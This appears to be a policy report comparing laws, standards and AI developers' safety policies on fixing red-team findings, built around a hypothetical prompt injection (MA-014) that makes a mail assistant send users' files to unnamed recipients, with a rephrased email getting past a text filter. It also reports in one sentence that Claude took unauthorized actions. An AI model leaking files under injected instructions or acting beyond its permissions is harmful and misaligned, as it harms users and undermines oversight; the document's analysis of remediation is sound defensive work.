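The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, extends the rules on defective products to software and AI. Victims don't have to prove negligence, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect it could have removed with a security update. But the directive covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted private data, so a leaked file usually isn't covered unless the leak caused one of these.

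### Written findings as evidence

Some companies worry that a good tracker will help people sue them. In a US lawsuit, the other side can usually demand relevant internal documents before trial. The record for MA-014 would show when the company learned of the problem, its estimate of nine leaks in 30 days, and which executive accepted the risk. If the company had then done nothing, a jury might award punitive damages on top of compensation, because the record would show that it had consciously disregarded a danger. Gleave and Barton-Cooper suspect that this fear already discourages companies from answering reports.

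Some companies hire their testers through a law firm, hoping to keep the results confidential, but this doesn't always work. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court in 2020 ordered the bank to hand over a consultant's report commissioned through its lawyers, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. Red-team findings are even more clearly a business record, since engineers need them to fix the product. Restricting them to lawyers would also delay the fix.

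Avoiding written records is a poor defence, because negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have known as well as what this one knew. The EU's "reason to consider" test for high-risk systems works similarly. Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to document their adversarial testing. Courts can also penalise a company for destroying records when a lawsuit is likely.

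A record can also help the company. The one for MA-014 shows that engineers reproduced the attack two days after receiving the report, and that the company blocked nearly all leaks four days later. Without it, the company would have to rely on its employees' memories. US federal courts also generally don't allow a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, so a company has little reason to delay a fix for fear of seeming to admit fault. Signatories to the EU code recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and California exempts incident reports from public-records requests.

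The fear is therefore justified mainly for companies that record serious findings and don't act on them. Careful writing still helps. An engineer should record what the test showed and what remains uncertain, and let lawyers decide whether the company has broken a law. A company that rejects a mitigation should record the reason at the time, since an explanation written after a leak will be less convincing.

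### Two regimes that tie findings to repair

EU financial regulators already require something close to the process that AI developers follow voluntarily. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, authorities select important banks and other financial firms for threat-led penetration testing, in which red teams imitate real attackers against the firm's live systems. Selected firms are normally tested at least once every three years. After the authority notifies a firm that its test reports are complete, the firm has eight weeks to submit a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing them. For each finding, the plan must give the cause, the proposed measures, the expected completion date, the people responsible and the risk of leaving the flaw unfixed.

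Under this regime, a finding is enough to create the duty, even if no attacker has exploited the weakness. The authority also sees the plan, so a firm can't miss its deadlines unnoticed. But the regime covers only selected firms, and they set the completion dates in their own plans. A bank that used the mail assistant for an important function might have to include the assistant in such a test.

US rules for medical devices distinguish between urgent and routine repairs. Since March 2023, a company that applies to sell an internet-connected device has had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and handling vulnerabilities after sale. It must fix known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular, justified schedule, and those that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. For uncontrolled risks, FDA guidance from 2016 says the company should tell its customers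 and provide a repair plan within 30 days of learning of the vulnerability, and distribute a fix within 60 days. The FDA does not intend to enforce certain reporting requirements if the company meets these deadlines, the vulnerability has caused no known deaths or serious harm, and the company takes part in an information-sharing group.

Neither regime requires a complete fix, so similar rules could work for AI, where many vulnerabilities have none. Banks have to submit a plan, and under the FDA's guidance, manufacturers should reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, which they can do by limiting a function or isolating the device. The company could meet a similar rule for MA-014 with its narrow block. An AI law would still need a severity threshold, since a deadline for every odd chatbot answer would overwhelm developers and regulators. It would also have to require a retest, or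 companies could meet the deadline with a fix as weak as the mail assistant's text filter.

### The duties compared

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Law | Whom it binds | What triggers a duty | What they must do | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the voluntary code | Developers of models with systemic risk | Systemic risk that is not acceptable | Mitigate; restrict, withdraw or recall if necessary | Before going ahead; no fixed number of days |
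| The same, for incidents | The same developers | Serious harm involving the model | Report to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| EU AI Act, ban on abusive sexual images | Developers of systems that can foreseeably make them | Observed or reported misuse | Correct it with reasonable safeguards | No fixed number of days; in force since 2 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Their developers | Reason to think the system breaks the rules | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall; inform deployers | Immediately, but only from December 2027 or August 2028 |
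| EU Cyber Resilience Act, repair | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | A known exploitable vulnerability | Remove it before sale; repair later ones | Without delay, from 11 December 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reports | The same manufacturers | Active exploitation | Warn authorities and affected users | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a mitigation; in force since September 2026 |
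| GDPR | Organisations responsible for personal data | A leak of personal data that may put people at risk | Notify the regulator | 72 hours |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software developers | Harm from a defective product | Compensate the victim | Products sold after 9 December 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | A critical safety incident | Report to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
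| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | A safety incident | Report to the state | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | No developer | None; participation is voluntary | Nothing compulsory | No deadline |
| FTC Act | Most US businesses | An unfair or deceptive practice, which can include ignoring a known flaw | Take reasonable steps; make truthful claims | No fixed number of days |
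| US negligence law | Anyone who owes a duty of care | Harm from a danger they knew of or should have known of | Compensate the victim | After a successful claim |
| EU DORA, threat-led tests | Selected financial firms | A red-team finding | Submit a repair plan | 8 weeks after the authority's notice |
| US medical device law | Makers of internet-connected devices | A known unacceptable vulnerability | Repair it | On a regular schedule, or as soon as possible if critical; guidance suggests 60 days |

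## What standards and company safety policies require

No law sets a deadline for the mail assistant's company to fix MA-014, so customers and auditors may judge the company by voluntary standards instead. They may also look at the safety policy of its model's developer. In ISO and ETSI standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The requirements bind only organisations that adopt the standard or whose customers insist on it.

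### Guidance from NIST

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, mostly describes outcomes in the present tense rather than giving instructions. It groups them under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Manage covers what an organisation does after a test finds a problem. The organisation ranks risks by impact, likelihood and available resources, then plans and documents how it will respond to the most important ones. It can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept them.

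Manage also includes documenting residual risks to "downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users". A company could do this in a file that its customers never see. A separate outcome covers telling people about incidents and errors, but an open finding that has harmed nobody may not count as either.

One passage comes closer to an instruction. When an AI system's risks are unacceptable, for instance because severe harm is occurring, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed", though each organisation decides for itself which risks are unacceptable.

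NIST's July 2024 generative AI profile adds about 200 suggested actions, including red-teaming, regular checks that security measures still work, and criteria for deactivating a system. A company that had set such criteria would have decided before 3 November what leak rate justified switching off file sending. NIST's January 2025 draft guidance on misuse of powerful models recommends managing the risk before release and responding to evidence of misuse afterwards. None of the three documents specifies how many days a repair should take.

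### The federal plan of action and milestones

US federal agencies have to keep a "plan of action and milestones", a list of known weaknesses and how they intend to fix them. According to NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, the plan is meant to correct weaknesses found in assessments and reduce or eliminate "known vulnerabilities in the system". Agencies and many of their contractors must follow the catalogue, and others can choose to.

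Each entry lists the weakness, how the agency found it, who is responsible, what resources the repair needs, the milestones and the completion date. In 2001, the White House budget office told agencies never to change the original completion date. If a repair ran late, the agency recorded the actual date separately, so a reader could see both.

The catalogue requires a deadline but lets each organisation choose its length. For years FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, set it at 30 days for high-risk vulnerabilities, 90 for moderate ones and 180 for low ones. The catalogue also requires organisations to test software updates for effectiveness and side effects before installing them. These ordinary security rules suit a prompt injection finding better than most AI guidance does.

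### ISO and ETSI standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes a management system for AI. An organisation can pay an outside auditor to certify that it complies. When the organisation fails to meet a requirement, it must control and correct the failure, deal with the consequences, look for the cause, check for similar failures elsewhere and "review the effectiveness of any corrective action taken", though the standard sets no deadline. It must also keep evidence of what it did, and managers must approve any remaining risk.

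The organisation may have written the requirement itself. MA-014 breaks the company's rule that the assistant must not send a file to anyone its user has not named. Without that rule, an auditor would have had less to hold the company to. A certificate therefore shows that a company has a process and follows it, but a company with lax rules can earn one too.

Two older standards cover vulnerability reports: ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports from outsiders and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the company's internal handling, from verifying a report to releasing a remedy. Both mix requirements with recommendations, and neither sets a deadline for fixes. They treat a vulnerability as behaviour that violates a written or implied security policy. MA-014 clearly qualifies, but a jailbreak that produces weapon instructions qualifies only if the developer counts its rules on harmful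 answers as part of its security policy, and many vendors do not.

The European standards body ETSI has written a standard specifically for AI security, EN 304 223. HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* (2026) says the standard came out in late 2025 and gives considerable weight to vulnerability management and security testing. HackerOne sells services in both areas. ETSI built on a UK government code of practice from January 2025. Under that code, developers "shall" provide security updates where possible and notify the organisations that operate the system. If no update is possible, they "shall" have a way to escalate the problem to customers and other developers, which is unusually useful for AI findings. The code is weaker on testing, because developers only "should" share their test findings with operators and test again after a major update.

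ISO has no published standard on AI red-teaming, but it has been working on one, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, since April 2025. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* page still listed it as a project in August 2026. ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* describes the planned document as guidance on terms, risks, and how to plan and carry out an assessment. If it stays guidance, no organisation will be able to fail an audit against it. ISO published a more general specification on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, in November 2025, and that one does contain requirements (ISO, 2025). BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* describes a further proposal, which would cover quality assessment of text-generating systems and include red-teaming as one of the methods.

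### An audit of MA-014

Suppose an auditor checks the company's handling of MA-014 in late November, using ISO/IEC 42001 and the federal plan of action.

| What the auditor asks for | Source | What the company can show |
|---|---|---|
| Action to control the problem | ISO/IEC 42001 | A block since 9 November; none of 3,000 test requests got past it |
| Action on the consequences | ISO/IEC 42001 | Daily log searches since the finding |
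| The cause, and any similar problems | ISO/IEC 42001 | Two calendar attacks under the same finding; no measurement of private text in draft replies |
| A review of whether each fix worked | ISO/IEC 42001 | Text filter: 0 leaks in 200 with the original email, 8 in 200 with a reworded one |
| Approval of the remaining risk | ISO/IEC 42001 | An acceptance signed by the head of product, valid until 6 December |
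| A responsible person and the source of the finding | Plan of action | A named manager; a hired tester |
| Resources needed for the repair | Plan of action | Nothing recorded |
| Milestones with dates | Plan of action | The block on 9 November and the fix on 6 December, with nothing between |

The failed text filter would not count against the company. It shows that somebody tested the fix properly and kept the finding open.

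The missing milestones are a bigger problem, because if the confirmation screen is late, nobody will have to admit it until 6 December. The company should have set one date for finishing the screen and another for retesting it, early enough to fix whatever the tester finds before the deadline.

The auditor's hardest question would be about the consequences. The company has estimated the assistant's future leaks, but the vulnerability presumably existed before the tester found it. At about nine leaks in 30 days, two months of earlier use would have leaked about 18 files. The company should search its old logs for those files and tell the people affected.

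### What Anthropic promises

Large developers have their own safety policies for the most serious risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 of them as they stood in December 2025. Nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. These conditions usually apply when a model gains a dangerous ability before the company has suitable safeguards. When red-teamers report a finding in a deployed model, the company typically already knows about the ability but learns that a safeguard is weaker than it thought. A commitment to delay release until safeguards are ready therefore doesn't settle whether to withdraw the model.

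Anthropic's policy has changed the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not implement adequate mitigations before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still stated a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

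The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It commits Anthropic to a delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can make a strong case that its own model is safe. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" pausing.

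Anthropic's policy sets no deadline for fixing a new universal jailbreak for biological weapons. The company has said it will keep its classifiers for blocking such jailbreaks at least as robust as the first ones it used, but it gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. If its practice falls short of what it has described, it must track the change and report it, generally in its next public risk report. These reports come out every three to six months, and each can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. A weakness found just after one report's cut-off could therefore be missing from the public reports for about seven months.

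The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If their case relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. This check is useful because a company can easily claim that its rivals are no safer, and outsiders would find that hard to verify. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust.

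The policy's four capability thresholds cover two levels of chemical and biological weapons capability, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. None deals specifically with cyberattacks, so the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension would not have crossed any of them.

In February 2026, Anthropic set a public goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that found jailbreaks of its biological and chemical classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It reached the goal in October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Better searching will produce more findings, but Anthropic has published no similar goal for fixing them.

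### What the other developers promise

The next table draws on METR's comparison and on the policies themselves, in the versions in force in December 2025.

| Developer | If safeguards are inadequate | Deadline for a fix | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It will not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risk; "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development | None | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
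| Google DeepMind | It has conditions for halting deployment and development | None | Internal governance bodies |
| Meta | It will stop development if it cannot mitigate a critical risk | None | Senior company leaders |
| xAI | It would temporarily shut down a system whose continued use materially raised the risk of catastrophe | None | The company |

xAI's promise is the only one in the table that clearly describes switching off a system already in use, though only in extreme circumstances. The others mostly govern release. All four leave the decision with the company, so the executives who want to sell the model can also accept its risks.

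By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that this system of voluntary pledges has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

Companies sometimes pause work without having promised to. OpenAI paused some work in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), while Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might call for a pause. Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some training too. Anthropic moved teams to security work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning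 to its usual job.

On 30 November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its next model will be six weeks late, and more than 100 staff are moving to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

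In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it still paused in November. The promise mattered less than Anthropic's critics might have expected, but customers can't plan around a decision that executives make case by case. Anthropic's chief executive seems to accept part of this point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but proposes laws requiring risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development. He also wants independent evaluators to work inside companies with employee-like access. These evaluators could read the tracker and see how long each serious finding had been open, which no outsider can do now.

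### How outsiders grade the developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades nine AI companies twice a year. For the Summer 2026 index, seven experts reviewed public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. They graded 37 indicators in six areas, chose their own weights, and gave reasons. The institute averaged their grades and kept individual grades confidential.

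| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The panel's comments are more useful than its grades for understanding how companies handle findings. It recommended that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding the internal safety group. It could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. At xAI, it found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment. METR had counted xAI among the companies with conditions for halting deployment because it recorded whether a policy contained such conditions, while the panel judged whether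 they would have any effect.

Small differences between grades mean little. A C+ on the index starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. If one of the seven experts had graded OpenAI one step higher throughout, its average would have risen by about 0.04 and it would have kept its C+ from the previous edition. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large to result from one expert grading slightly higher.

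The index also has limitations. Its evidence stops at 3 June 2026, six days before Anthropic released Fable 5. A company that documents its work well will probably score higher than one that does the same work privately. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so it may be inclined to find voluntary measures inadequate, although the experts assign the grades. The grades don't certify how safely a particular model behaves in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes. The index also has no grade for how quickly companies fix findings or how often their fixes pass a retest, so a deployer choosing a supplier should ask for those figures directly.

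### Deadlines, retests and warnings to deployers

| Document | Time limit for a fix | Retest of the fix | Telling deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | None | Not specifically | Documents residual risk; communicates incidents and errors |
| NIST SP 800-53, with the plan of action | Required, but each organisation sets it | Required for software updates | Not covered |
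| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Required | A plan for communicating incidents |
| ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111 | None | Recommended | Advisories, usually once a remedy exists |
| ETSI EN 304 223, following the UK code | None | Recommended after major updates | Required for updates; recommended for test findings |
| Anthropic's policy | None | Not for each finding | Public risk reports every three to six months |
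| Policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | None | Not for each finding | Not for each finding |

The requirements in the last column are the weakest. A hospital that uses the mail assistant can protect its records within minutes by switching off file sending, but only if somebody tells it about MA-014. Most of these documents cover telling customers about an update or an incident, so the hospital may not hear about MA-014 during the weeks when it most needs to.

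### The case for and against deadlines

Anthropic's history is some of the best evidence against fixed deadlines. Its first policy required new evaluations every three months. In 2024 it completed one set three days late, partly because its teams were improving their methods, and considered the safety risk from the delay minimal. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A deadline for fixes could do more harm if it encouraged weak ones like the mail assistant's text filter.

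A deadline is also hard to justify when nobody knows how to fix the problem. A developer that promised to eliminate every universal jailbreak within 30 days would almost certainly break its promise and, in California, risk a fine. Some jailbreaks need a new classifier and others a redesign, so no single deadline would suit every finding.

These are good arguments against a deadline for a complete fix, but much weaker ones against a deadline for deciding what to do, because a company can always restrict a feature, withdraw a product or have a senior person accept the risk in writing. OpenAI has already built a similar deadline into the monitoring of its models. Fortune (2026) describes new tools that are meant to alert safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that enforce the time limit by automatically pausing the model if nobody resolves the alert in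 that time.

A difficult finding with no deadline tends to be put off in favor of work that has one, such as the next release. Anthropic could meet a rule that gave it, for example, 14 days after confirming a universal jailbreak to show a retested mitigation, restrict access, or have its board accept the risk until a stated date. Its 2024 plans for responding to jailbreaks included retraining classifiers, testing them against newly discovered attacks, and adjusting the model's instructions if a patch had to wait. Those plans were non-binding and set no time limits, but they suggest that Anthropic is familiar with this work.

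The mail assistant's company can write such a rule into its supply contract even if its model's developer hasn't adopted one. The contract can also require the developer to report serious open findings within a few days and let the company switch suppliers if the developer misses the date.
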